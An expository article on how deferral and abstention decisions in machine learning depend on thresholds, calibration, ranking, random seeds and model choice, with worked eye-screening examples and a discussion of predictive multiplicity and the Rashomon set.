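# How sensitive deferral decisions are to the settings and form of the models behind them

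## What a deferral decision is made of

Many machine learning systems act on a model's output in some cases and defer or abstain in others. Deferral means handing the case to a person or another system, while abstention means giving no answer, without assigning the case to anyone. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) gives typical uses: a doubtful tumour scan goes to a radiologist, a borderline loan application goes to an analyst, and a car in dense fog slows down or stops. The system decides whether to act on the output using numbers that a model computes for each case. Those numbers depend on the data and on settings that developers must choose because the data do not determine them, so two teams with the same data can defer different cases.

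Eye screening shows the parts of a deferral decision. Screening programmes use photographs of the back of the eye to look for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that is a leading cause of blindness among working-age adults in rich countries. Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, trained a neural network on 35,126 such photographs to separate healthy eyes from diseased ones. They used dropout, which switches off random units of the network during training, and left it on afterwards, so the network gave a slightly different output each time it processed the same image. The average of those outputs served as the prediction and their standard deviation as the measure of uncertainty. One image, with an average of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14, was correctly labelled healthy, while another, with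 an average of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27, was wrongly labelled diseased. When the researchers set aside the 20% of test images with the largest standard deviations, accuracy on the rest was at least 90%, against about 87% when they set aside a random 20%. They suggest sending patients with uncertain images for further tests or straight to a specialist.

A deferral decision has four parts. The prediction is the answer the system would give if it acted alone. The uncertainty score, here the spread, is the number the system computes for each case to decide whether to defer. The threshold is the score beyond which the system defers the case. The recipient is whoever takes over the case.

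It is easy to run these together. The eye network has a cut-off of 0.5 that turns the average into a diagnosis, and a separate cut-off on the spread that settles deferral, and a developer can move either one without touching the other. "Referral" in the medical sense is also not the same thing as deferral. The University Hospital of Navarre in Spain has used a screening tool since July 2020 which Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues (2025), in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, describe in detail. One network scores signs of disease, another scores whether the photograph is good enough to grade, and the tool proposes sending the patient to an ophthalmologist if either result calls for it. A patient with visible haemorrhages goes on because the model found something. A patient with a blurred photograph goes on because the model could not be relied on, and only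 that is deferral. (A general practitioner reviews every proposal, so in Navarre the tool does not yet act alone at all.)

### Three ways to build it

The most common design takes an uncertainty score from a model trained to answer every case, and defers when the score passes a threshold. Leibig and colleagues used the spread of the model's predictions as the score. A simpler version defers when the probability a classifier assigns to its top answer is low.

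Another design trains the model with "defer" as an extra option. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) uses a network with one output for the prediction and another for whether to keep or drop the case, and trains both together towards a chosen share of cases to keep. The network therefore learns to predict mainly for the cases it will answer. But the developer has to set more in advance: the target share and the weight of the penalty for missing it, which Geifman and El-Yaniv set to 32.

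The remaining design compares the estimated value of each thing the system could do, typically acting, asking, or falling back on a safe default. In the example of the car in fog, with invented numbers, *q* is the estimated chance of an obstacle ahead. Driving on carries a loss of 100 if there is an obstacle, so its expected loss is 100*q*. Asking a remote operator carries a loss of 2 from the delay, and the operator misses one obstacle in ten, with the same loss of 100, so the expected loss is 2 + 10*q*. Stopping always carries a loss of 6. Driving on has the lowest expected loss while *q* is below about 0.022, asking has the lowest from there up to 0.4, and stopping has the lowest above that. These two thresholds are calculated from the estimates rather than chosen directly, so they move when the estimates change, including the guess about how often the operator misses an obstacle.

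### Chow's rule

The standard account of where to set a threshold goes back to work on machine character recognition. Chow (1957) assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out the general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate under the best possible rule.

The derivation is short. Let a correct answer cost 0, an error cost 1 and a deferral cost *c*. Let *p* be the probability, given everything the model has as input, that its best answer is correct. Acting then costs 0 with probability *p* and 1 with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is 1 − *p*. Deferring costs *c* whatever the truth turns out to be. Deferring is therefore cheaper exactly when *c* < 1 − *p*, which is to say when

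*p* < 1 − *c*.

If a specialist's look at a photograph costs a tenth as much as a wrong diagnosis, the system should defer every case in which its probability of being right is below 0.9. Only the ratio of the two costs matters. When there are two possible answers, the more likely one has a probability of at least 0.5, so the system never defers if deferring costs more than half as much as a wrong diagnosis. The constant *c* also has to cover the recipient's mistakes, which requires the strong assumption that specialists are equally likely to be wrong in every case.

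Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, extend the argument to any schedule of losses. The system should defer when the expected loss of its best answer exceeds the loss assigned to deferral. Instead of assigning a loss to deferral, a developer may fix the highest tolerable error rate or the share of cases the system must handle. They prove that all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to sort cases by expected loss and defer those above a cutoff, and that only the cutoff differs.

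All of this assumes that *p* is the true probability, but a real system has only an estimate. In *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) gave a two-class example in which the estimate is too high for one class and too low for the other. The system then keeps some cases it should defer and defers some it should keep, and no single threshold corrects both errors. They proposed a separate threshold for each class and got better accuracy than with a single threshold at every deferral rate up to 20% on optical and radar images of English farmland. But they chose the thresholds on the same test data they used to report the results, and several thresholds will nearly always beat one on the data used to choose them. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though the theoretical point doesn't depend on it.

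### Ten cases

Coverage is the share of cases the system does not defer, and the deferral rate is the share it does. Selective risk is the error rate on the cases it keeps. A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold changes. Suppose a model grades ten eye photographs on a five-stage scale and gives each grade a probability of being correct. The uncertainty score is one minus that probability. Each row of the table shows the result of keeping the case in that row and all those above it.

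| Case | Stated probability | Outcome | Coverage | Selective risk | Selective risk with a perfect order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.97 | right | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.91 | wrong | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 50% | 20% | 0% |
| 6 | 0.84 | right | 60% | 17% | 0% |
| 7 | 0.78 | right | 70% | 14% | 0% |
| 8 | 0.70 | wrong | 80% | 25% | 13% |
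| 9 | 0.62 | right | 90% | 22% | 22% |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 100% | 30% | 30% |

Deferring the three least certain cases cuts the error rate from 30% to 14%. Deferring three more raises it to 25%, because case 4 is a confident mistake that is now one of four remaining cases instead of one of seven. The last column is for a hypothetical score that ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure real systems by their distance from this bound. Here, that distance is 14 percentage points at 70% coverage.

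### Ranking and calibration

A confidence score ranks well if answers with higher scores are more often right. It is calibrated if the stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the answers given with probability 0.8 are correct. A model can have either property without the other. If it assigned 0.70 to all ten photographs, it would be calibrated, since seven are right, but its scores would not help in choosing which to defer. If it instead assigned 0.999 to the seven right answers and 0.998 to the three wrong ones, it would rank them perfectly but be badly overconfident.

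The model in the table is also overconfident, since its stated probabilities average 0.82 and its accuracy is 0.70. Ten cases are far too few to measure calibration, but they are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the developer corrects the overconfidence by subtracting 0.12 from every probability. The order stays the same, so a clinic that always sends on the three least certain photographs still sends on the same three. But a clinic that follows Chow's rule with a deferral cost of 0.2, and so a threshold of 0.80, keeps six cases before the correction and three after it.

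Developers often recalibrate a finished model with temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by one fitted number, in the hope of improving deferral. Rabanser and Papernot argue that such corrections do little to bring the ranking of cases closer to the perfect order, because they stretch or compress the scale but rarely reorder the cases. In their experiments, temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking.

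A rule that defers a fixed share of cases needs only a good ranking. A rule that keeps the error rate under a limit also needs enough labelled cases to set the cutoff. Chow's rule needs calibrated probabilities as well as a good ranking, especially near the threshold, where a small error in the probability can change the decision. Comparing the values of acting, asking and stopping requires the most, because every estimate must be accurate on a common scale.

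In principle, a model trained to defer doesn't need probabilities, but its built-in cut-off can still miss the intended coverage, which is the share of cases the model keeps. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, Geifman and El-Yaniv aimed for 75% coverage, but their network kept 80% of the test images. An ordinary classifier with a threshold chosen on its training images kept 64%. They correct this by resetting the threshold on new images, which need no labels. By their formula, a thousand of these images bring coverage within about 4 percentage points of the target with 95% confidence.

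### Two kinds of uncertainty

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the outcome and would remain even with unlimited data. *PLEX* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an ambiguous image on which human raters disagree, and distinguishes this from uncertainty that comes from the choice of model. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model, and it should shrink as data accumulate. For example, a network that has seen few photographs from a new camera has high epistemic uncertainty about them.

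The two can hide behind the same probability. Take an ensemble, several separately trained models whose average is the prediction and whose spread measures uncertainty. For one photograph every member gives a probability of disease of 0.5. For another, half the members give 0.1 and half give 0.9. The average is 0.5 both times, and Chow's rule applied to the average makes no distinction between them. A threshold on the spread, like the one in the eye-screening study, keeps the first photograph and defers the second. The variance of the outcome splits accordingly. If the members give probabilities *p*ᵢ with average *p̄*, then

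*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + variance of *p*ᵢ,

where the first term on the right is the aleatoric part and the second the epistemic part. For the first photograph this gives 0.25 = 0.25 + 0, and for the second 0.25 = 0.09 + 0.16. The split is only as good as the set of models behind it: members that all share one mistake show no spread.

The kind of uncertainty also affects whether deferring will help. A specialist who sees only the same ambiguous photograph may do no better than the model. But how much uncertainty is irreducible depends on the information available. The ophthalmologists in Navarre also have the patient's history and blood-sugar readings, so they can reduce some of the uncertainty that the network cannot.

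### What a developer can vary

The random seed fixes the random parts of training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. If dropout is left on after training, each pass through the model also switches off a random set of units.

Hyperparameters, such as the dropout rate, are settings the developer chooses before or around training. Leibig and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.2 in their own network and compared it with a public network that used 0.5. Geifman and El-Yaniv, who used the same dropout method as a baseline, set the rate to 0.5 for classifying images and 0.05 for predicting the strength of concrete.

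Model form covers the architecture, the input features and the assumed probability distribution. The public eye network combines both of a patient's eyes, while the one Leibig and colleagues built takes a single eye. For moderate disease, they report an area under the curve, which is the chance that a random diseased image scores higher than a random healthy one, of 0.927 for their network and 0.947 for the public one on all the test images. After each network had deferred its most uncertain 30%, both scored 0.956. These equal averages don't show whether the two networks deferred the same patients.

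Data preparation comes before any of this. The Navarre team cropped every photograph to the circle of the eye and resized it to 700 pixels a side for the disease network and 400 for the quality network. Researchers also have to decide which grades count as diseased. Leibig and colleagues tried two cut-offs. A mild case counts as diseased under one but not the other, so the choice changes what the network has to detect as well as its results.

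Whether a patient sees a specialist should depend on the costs, the ambiguity of the photograph, the recipient's skill and any real gap in the training data. It should not depend on the seed, since nobody could explain to a patient why a different shuffle of the training images would have sent her home. Hyperparameters and model form are harder to classify, because some of these choices reflect a defensible assumption about the problem and others are defaults that nobody revisited. Geifman and El-Yaniv, for example, say that they did not tune the weight on one of their two training objectives. If retraining with a new seed changes the answer for a patient, that is a sign of epistemic uncertainty about her case and a reason to defer it.

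## How a shift in the estimate changes which cases are deferred

Retraining a model with a new seed changes its estimate for nearly every case, usually by a little. The deferral decision changes only for cases whose estimate crosses the threshold, and the share of cases that do this is called the flip rate. For a system that follows Chow's rule, a short calculation gives the flip rate and the resulting loss.

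### The same shift for every case

If an error has a loss of 1 and a deferral has a loss of *c*, the system should defer when *p*, its probability of being right, is below *t* = 1 − *c*. Suppose its estimate of *p* is always too high by the same small amount *d*. The system then acts whenever *p* + *d* is at least *t*, so it acts on cases with *p* between *t* − *d* and *t* that it should defer. It still decides all other cases correctly.

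Let *f* be the density of cases at the threshold, that is, the share of cases per unit of probability. If *f* is 2, a band of probabilities 0.01 wide holds 2% of the cases. The band of wrong decisions is *d* wide, so

flip rate ≈ *f* × *d*.

For a case inside the band, acting has an expected cost of 1 − *p* and deferring costs *c*. The difference, 1 − *p* − *c*, is the same as *t* − *p*. It runs from 0 at the threshold to *d* at the far edge of the band, so it averages *d*/2. Multiplying by the share of cases in the band gives

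added cost per case ≈ *f* × *d* × *d*/2 = *f* *d*²/2.

If the estimates are too low by *d*, both formulas stay the same, but the mistakes are needless deferrals.

In an invented example, a clinic has 10,000 eye photographs, each deferral counts as 0.2 of an error, so the threshold is 0.80, and *f* is 2. (A developer can estimate *f* by counting the photographs with scores near the threshold. Here, 400 scores between 0.79 and 0.81 would give 2.) An upward shift of 0.02 flips 400 cases and adds the equivalent of 4 errors. If *f* stays constant over the whole range, an upward shift of 0.2, ten times as large, flips 4,000 cases and adds the equivalent of 400 errors, a hundred times as many.

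The figure of 4 is the difference between two larger amounts. After the small shift, 400 fewer photographs go to a specialist, which subtracts 400 × 0.2 = 80. The system gets about 79% of those photographs right and about 84 of them wrong, which adds about 84. The two amounts nearly cancel only because the clinic, when it set *c*, chose to count one error as equal to five deferrals.

Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive the same loss more generally, for any choice between two actions whose payoffs depend on a yes-or-no outcome. A wrong probability causes no loss unless it changes the decision, so a badly calibrated model can still make good decisions if its errors lie away from the threshold. When a wrong probability does change the decision, the loss is proportional to the distance between the threshold and the observed frequency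 of the outcome among cases with that score. With Chow's costs, the loss equals that distance. They tested this on six pretrained language classifiers, 14 hate-speech datasets and 11 thresholds. The estimated loss accounted for most of the variation in how much recalibration helped (*r*² = 0.88), while the usual measures of calibration error accounted for very little.

The square in the formula depends on how the cases are spread. In *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers*, Audibert and Tsybakov (2007) studied ordinary two-class decisions with a threshold of one half and no deferral. They assume that the share of cases within a distance *s* of the threshold is at most a constant times *s*^α. By their argument, estimation errors no larger than δ then add a loss of order δ^(1+α) at most. A bounded density corresponds to α = 1, which gives the square. If no cases lie near the threshold,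 small errors add no loss, and if cases bunch tightly around it, the bound is nearly proportional to δ. *Lasso type classifiers with a reject option* (2007) reports a similar result for classifiers that can defer: the excess loss falls quickly as data accumulate if few cases lie near the two thresholds.

People can also push cases towards a threshold. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) considers teams that release a change to a language-model system once it passes an offline test. Thresholds set from estimates keep the average rate of wrong releases within its limit as data accumulate, but they don't guarantee that limit for a change right at the threshold. The average has some margin because most released changes pass comfortably. Teams that keep revising a change and stop as soon as it passes use up that margin. A clinic that retook every blurred photograph until its quality score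 just passed would raise *f* in the same way.

### Flips that the deferral rate does not show

A new seed is more likely to raise some estimates and lower others than to move them all together. Suppose each estimate has its own random error *e*, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.02. For a given *e*, the decision is wrong if the threshold lies between *p* and *p* + *e*, so the affected cases fall in a band of width |*e*|. The flip rate is therefore *f* times the average of |*e*|. For normally distributed errors, that average is about 0.8 standard deviations, or 0.016, so about 3.2% of cases flip. The added loss, measured in errors, is *f* times the average of *e*², divided by 2, which is again 4 errors per 10,000 cases.

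Of those 320 or so flips, about 160 go from deferred to kept and about 160 go the other way. The number of deferred cases changes only by the chance difference in size between the two groups, typically around 15 cases, or 0.15 percentage points. A clinic that monitored only its deferral rate would miss these flips and would have to compare decisions case by case to find them. The uniform shift of 0.02, by contrast, would have moved the rate by 4 points.

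Nobody has the true probabilities, so in practice a developer compares two trained models. The models disagree on a case when the threshold lies between their estimates. If their errors are independent and of this size, the estimates differ by about 1.13 standard deviations on average, so the models disagree on 4.5% of cases, although each differs from the ideal decision on only 3.2%.

Even a systematic shift can leave the deferral rate unchanged. When there are two possible answers, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes Chow's rule with two edges. In the eye-screening example, the system answers "diseased" if the probability of disease is above 0.8, "healthy" if it is below 0.2, and defers in between. Suppose a new model raises every probability of disease by 0.02. Photographs just below 0.8 move from deferred to "diseased", and photographs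 just below 0.2 move from "healthy" to deferred. If each edge has half the density, 200 photographs move at each. The deferral rate stays the same, but 400 decisions flip, because 200 patients lose their referral and 200 others gain one.

### A fixed threshold or a fixed share

So far the threshold has been a fixed number. If the clinic instead defers the least certain fifth of its photographs, a change in the estimates that keeps the photographs in the same order flips no decisions, as in the example of the ten graded photographs. The uniform shift of 0.02, which flipped 400 cases when the threshold was fixed at 0.80, now flips none. Random errors change the order, so they flip about as many cases under either rule.

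A clinic that wants to keep Chow's rule can move the threshold instead. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that if the observed frequency never falls as the score rises, the right threshold gives decisions as good as recalibrating the model would. For a model that overstates every probability by 0.02, the new threshold is 0.82. The clinic needs the same labelled cases to find this threshold as it would to recalibrate.

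Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, compared the two kinds of rule on software that marks blood vessels in photographs of the retina and defers doubtful pixels. One uncertainty score came from 30 passes with dropout left on, the other from the disagreement between predictions on six flipped or rotated copies of the image. With one fixed threshold for all images, tuned separately for each score, the system deferred 33.4% of pixels using the dropout score and 13.2% using the other. With a threshold that defers a fixed share of every image, it deferred 25% using either. For the score from flipped and rotated copies, the fixed share cut the error rate on the remaining pixels by 79.5%, against 55.1% for the fixed threshold, but it deferred nearly twice as many pixels, so that comparison favours it unfairly. Its advantage is clearer for the dropout score, where it cut the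 error rate by 42.4% against 26.5% while deferring fewer pixels. The whole test used 20 images, and Maganti tuned the thresholds on four.

Temperature scaling preserves the order of cases by confidence when there are two classes, but it may not when there are more. Suppose a model with three classes gives one photograph raw scores of 2, 0 and 0, and another 1.2, 0 and −10. The probability of the top answer is 0.79 for the first and 0.77 for the second. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 2 lowers these probabilities to 0.58 and 0.64, which reverses the order. The first falls further because it has two plausible alternatives to its top answer, and the probabilities of both rise when the scores move closer together.

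Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance*, found this reordering when they compared 523 image classifiers on a benchmark of everyday photographs. Temperature scaling usually improved the ranking, though models whose fitted divisor was above 1 tended to rank cases worse afterwards. Rabanser and Papernot, by contrast, found that temperature scaling improved calibration but not ranking. In a system with many classes, then, recalibration can change which cases are deferred even when the share deferred is fixed.

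Deferring a fixed share also has a drawback when the cases themselves change. Maganti notes that it defers pixels the model got right in easy images and may defer too few in hard ones. If a clinic's camera develops a fault and the model is truly less likely to be right about every photograph, Chow's rule will correctly send more of them to a specialist, while a fixed share will send the same proportion as before. The clinic can't tell from the scores alone whether the estimates have drifted or the photographs have become harder, so it needs labelled cases.

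### Are flips near the threshold harmless?

Under these formulas, flipped decisions may do little harm. If a calibrated model gives a photograph 0.79 and the threshold is 0.80, the expected loss is 0.21 for acting and 0.20 for deferring, so the wrong choice adds only 0.01. A retrained model could therefore flip many such near-ties while doing almost no harm, and a high flip rate alone need not worry a clinic.

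The arithmetic holds only if the estimates are close to the true probabilities, not just to each other. Audibert and Tsybakov use the fact that when a decision differs from the ideal one, the true probability is no further from the threshold than the estimation error, so a small error means a small loss. But two versions of a model can differ by only 0.02 and both be far off. Suppose the first version in the clinic example already overstates every probability by 0.10, and retraining adds another 0.02. Retraining flips 400 cases, as before, but their true probabilities now lie between 0.68 and 0.70. Acting on them gives an average loss of 0.31 per case, compared with 0.20 for deferring, which adds the equivalent of 44 errors instead of 4. A shift of 0.02 in the other direction would have reduced the loss by the equivalent of 36 errors. When a model is already wrong, a small shift changes the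 loss roughly in proportion to its size, and the direction of the shift determines whether the loss rises or falls.

Errors in the estimates may be especially large near the threshold. In their two-class example, Fumera and colleagues assumed that estimates are accurate where the classes are well separated and poor where they overlap, which they say agrees with real experiments. The overlap is also where a system defers. Tortorella (2007), in *An Empirical Comparison of Ideal and Empirical ROC-Based Reject Rules*, concluded from experiments on two-class problems that Chow's rule is inappropriate when the probability estimates are unreliable.

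Calibration doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns averages. Suppose 400 photographs all score 0.80, 200 from an old camera and 200 from a new one. The model is right on 65% of the old camera's photographs and 95% of the new one's, so it is perfectly calibrated at that score. Deferring all 400 gives a loss of 80. Acting on all 400 gives the same loss, since the model makes 70 errors on the old camera's photographs and 10 on the new one's. But switching from deferral to action raises the loss for the old camera's patients from 40 to 70 and lowers it for the others from 40 to 10. If a retrained model switched only the old camera's photographs, the total loss would rise by 30.

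Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score the grouping loss. They prove that it affects decisions most when the score is at the threshold. With Chow's costs, the avoidable cost per case at the threshold lies between the variance and half its square root. In the camera example, the variance is 0.0225 and the avoidable cost is 0.075 per photograph, which is the upper limit. Deferring only the old camera's photographs would save the equivalent of 30 errors, which no single threshold on the score can do. In their hate-speech experiments, an estimate of this loss accounted for about half of the variation in how much fine-tuning and similar methods added after recalibration, while the standard measures of accuracy and calibration accounted for at most a tenth. Hidden subgroups therefore seem to matter for real decisions, at least in that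 task.

The defence also assumes that every error is equally bad. In the first example, the shift of 0.02 moved 400 photographs from the specialist to the system, for a net loss of 4. If a wrong diagnosis is ten times as bad for one in twenty of these patients, for example because they have sight in only one eye, the net loss rises to about 42. The clinic could set a higher threshold for such patients, but only if it knows who they are.

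Finally, deferring and not deferring may be nearly tied for the clinic, but not necessarily for the patient. Most of the cost of a deferral may be the specialist's time, which the clinic pays for, while the patient bears most of the harm from a wrong diagnosis. A patient at 0.79 who loses her referral because of a new seed takes on a 21% chance of a wrong answer, while the clinic gets the saving that offsets this risk in the calculation. Any threshold will separate some patients who are almost alike, which a clinic can defend by pointing to its costs, but that defense doesn't cover treating two patients with the same true probability differently only because of random errors in one training run.

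## Equally accurate models that differ in their confidence

Developers usually choose between models by their accuracy on a test set, but two models with the same accuracy can defer very different cases. In an invented eye-screening example, half the patients have the disease and a photograph can show two signs of it. Each sign gives the right answer for 80% of sick patients and 80% of healthy ones, and the two signs err independently. Model A uses only the first sign, so it is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a probability of 0.8. Model B does the same with the second sign. Model C uses both. Its answer is right with probability 0.94 for the 68% of patients whose signs agree, and with probability 0.5 for the other 32%. Its accuracy is therefore 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5, which is also 80%.

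All three models are calibrated. At a threshold of 0.75, A and B never defer, while C defers 32% of patients and gets 94% of the rest right. The patients C defers are exactly those for whom A and B give opposite answers, each assigning its own answer a probability of 0.8.

### The Rashomon set

In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman called this kind of situation the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which several witnesses give plausible but incompatible accounts of one crime. *Rashomon Capacity* (Hsu and du Pin Calmon, 2022) recounts that Breiman retrained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and reached 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

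The Rashomon set is the set of models whose overall error is within a small tolerance of a reference model's. If *L*(*h*) is the average loss of model *h*, *h*₀ is the reference model and ε is the tolerance, the set contains every available model with

*L*(*h*) ≤ *L*(*h*₀) + ε.

Hsu and du Pin Calmon suggest basing ε on the margin of error in the reference model's test result. On a test of 10,000 photographs, a measured error rate of 10% has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points, so a gap of that size between two models could easily be due to chance.

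Predictive multiplicity means that models in the Rashomon set give conflicting predictions for the same case. Two common measures count conflicting answers over a whole dataset of *n* cases:

ambiguity = (1/*n*) × the number of cases for which at least one model in the set gives a different answer from *h*₀

discrepancy = (1/*n*) × the largest number of answers that change when one model from the set replaces *h*₀

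Ambiguity can draw on a different model for each case, so it is never smaller than discrepancy.

Two other measures describe a single case and use probabilities instead of answers. The viable prediction range runs from the lowest to the highest probability that any model in the set gives the case. Rashomon Capacity, which Hsu and du Pin Calmon introduced, measures how far the models' probabilities lie from a common centre. For any weighting *w* of the models, one first finds the probabilities *q* that are closest to the models' outputs on average. Distance here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the extra log loss from using *q* when the model's own probabilities are correct. One then picks the weighting that makes this average distance as large as possible:

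*C* = max over *w* of min over *q* of Σ *w*ₕ KL(*h*(*x*) ‖ *q*), and Rashomon Capacity = 2^*C*,

with distances in bits. The result is 1 if all models give the same probabilities. It equals the number of possible answers if, for each answer, some model is certain of it.

The table applies these measures to five invented photographs and three models, D, E and F. Photograph 2 shows a healthy eye and the other four show diseased eyes, so each model is wrong once. As before, a model defers when the probability of disease it predicts is between 0.2 and 0.8.

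| Photograph | D | E | F | Rashomon Capacity | Answers conflict | Models that defer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.06 | no | E |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.03 | no | F |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 1.01 | yes | all |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 1.02 | yes | all |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.37 | yes | none |

With D as the reference model, ambiguity in the answers is 60% and discrepancy is 40%. For decisions to defer, ambiguity is 40% and discrepancy, which is then the largest flip rate for those decisions, is 20%. No photograph in this example has both kinds of conflict. On photographs 3 and 4 the answers conflict, but the patient goes to a specialist whichever model the clinic uses. On photographs 1 and 2 the models give the same answer but differ on whether to defer. E and F both defer three of the five photographs, but they send different patients to the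 specialist. Photograph 5 is the most worrying, because the answers conflict and no model defers.

Rashomon Capacity is highest for photograph 5 and low for the near-ties on photographs 3 and 4. Hsu and du Pin Calmon warn that it can look small even when the scores differ a great deal. For example, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.15 are almost opposite, but they give a capacity of only 1.37 out of a possible 2.

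Nobody can list the whole Rashomon set for neural networks, so measured values are underestimates. Hsu and du Pin Calmon compared 100 networks trained from random starting weights with a search that adjusts a trained network's weights to raise the probability of a chosen answer until the loss exceeds the tolerance. The search found more conflict than random retraining.

### How multiplicity differs from epistemic uncertainty

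Uncertainty and multiplicity both concern what the data do not settle, and a set of networks trained with different seeds can be used to estimate either. Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2025), in *Systemizing Multiplicity*, distinguish them by which models each includes. Calculations of uncertainty average over all possible models, weighted by how probable each is given the data, whereas multiplicity concerns only models good enough for a developer to deploy.

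Most measures of multiplicity are also based on the worst case, while measures of epistemic uncertainty average over the models. Suppose 999 out of 1,000 equally good models give a patient a probability of disease of 0.90 and one gives 0.10. The standard deviation is about 0.025, so a rule that defers cases with a large spread would probably not defer hers. Yet her viable prediction range runs from 0.10 to 0.90, and she counts fully towards ambiguity. High ambiguity can therefore come from a few unusual models that a developer is unlikely to pick.

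The other difference is in which development choices are allowed to vary. An estimate of epistemic uncertainty usually holds the architecture and data preparation fixed. Ganesh and colleagues include every choice in development, and distinguish between intentional choices, which a developer makes for a known effect, conventional ones, which follow habit, and arbitrary ones, such as the seed. A clinic could retrain one network several times, find that the copies' predictions barely differ, and still get different decisions from another architecture that performs equally well.

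Noise in the outcome can add to multiplicity, because more models perform about equally well when outcomes are hard to predict. But noise alone doesn't make the models' predictions conflict, as with the photograph that every member of the ensemble scored 0.5.

### Two hundred networks that differ only in their seed

In *Analyzing The Role Of Model Uncertainty For Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2020) measured how changing only the seed affects predictions of death in hospital. Their main dataset covers 46,520 patients admitted to intensive care at a Boston hospital, 9,974 of whom died there. They used a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step, and gave it each patient's medications, laboratory results and clinical notes in one-day blocks. After tuning the hyperparameters once, they trained 200 copies that differed only in their seed.

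The 200 networks had an average area under the curve of 0.8623 on the test patients, with a standard deviation of 0.0031. They were also about equally well calibrated, with an average calibration error of 0.016. A hospital choosing by these figures could have picked almost any of them. But their estimates for some patients varied widely, with the highest and lowest up to 57.5 percentage points apart.

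That figure is much larger than the usual gap between two networks, because it is the range over 200 of them. If the estimates for such a patient followed a normal distribution, a range of 57.5 points would mean a standard deviation of about 10 points, and two random networks would differ by about 12 points on average. This is still several times the 2-point shift in the clinic calculations above. A doctor could not infer the spread from the average estimate, because patients with the same average risk could have quite different spreads.

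Dusenberry and colleagues then turned the estimates into decisions. For each network separately, they set the threshold that caught 70% of deaths with as few false alarms as possible, so a uniform shift in one network's probabilities would not have changed its decisions. Even so, the networks disagreed strongly about one of the patients shown in the paper, though they agreed about another. The seed had therefore changed how the networks ranked patients as well as the scale of their probabilities. These were decisions to predict death rather than to defer, but the same kind of reordering could also change which patients are deferred when the decision depends on a confidence threshold.

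The seed also affected how well the networks performed for different groups of patients. Networks that performed better for men tended to perform worse for women (correlation −0.44). The spread of estimates rose with age, as did the death rate. Averaging all 200 networks barely changed the area under the curve, which was 0.8643, and the average alone does not show which patients' estimates differed between networks.

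### Architecture and training recipe

A new seed is the smallest change a developer can make to a model. In 2023, Galil and colleagues compared 523 image classifiers with larger differences, in architecture, size and training recipe. All of them sort photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, into 1,000 categories. The study used the probability of a model's top answer as its confidence score, and one test measured how much coverage each model could offer at a required accuracy.

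At a required accuracy of 99%, the best model kept 47% of the images. It was a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. Only vision transformers kept more than 30%. EfficientNet-V2-XL, a large network of a different design, was more accurate overall than a vision transformer called ViT-B/32-SAM, but it made so many mistakes among its most confident answers that no threshold raised its accuracy above 95%. ViT-B/32-SAM exceeded 95% whenever it kept less than half of the images. A developer who chose EfficientNet-V2-XL for its overall accuracy and then required 95% would have had to defer every image.

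Galil and colleagues compared pairs of models that differed only in one training method. Distillation, which trains a model to reproduce another model's outputs rather than just the correct labels, helped most. It almost always improved the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, typically by more than adversarial training or pretraining on a larger dataset did, and it also improved calibration the most. Distilled models often ranked their answers better than the models they had learned from. Networks that had been cut down in size and trained to copy their original versions also did better than the originals, though the researchers leave the reason open.

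Architecture alone does not explain the results either. Vision transformers trained with some other recipes lacked the advantage, even with similar amounts of data, and comparing their hyperparameters did not clearly explain why. The effect of size also depended on the model family. In one, larger models ranked their answers better but were worse calibrated, and in another the reverse was true. A developer who moves to a larger model therefore has to measure the new model's confidence again.

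### Evidence of agreement, and what recalibration does to it

Models with similar error rates can agree on most cases. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied RisCanvi, which Catalan prisons have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that a released prisoner will return to prison for a new offence. They used records of about 17,500 releases to build a pool of 78 simple scoring models with similar error rates. Two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of people released in 2019, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of them. This means that two random models disagreed about three times in ten on the remaining 30% or so.

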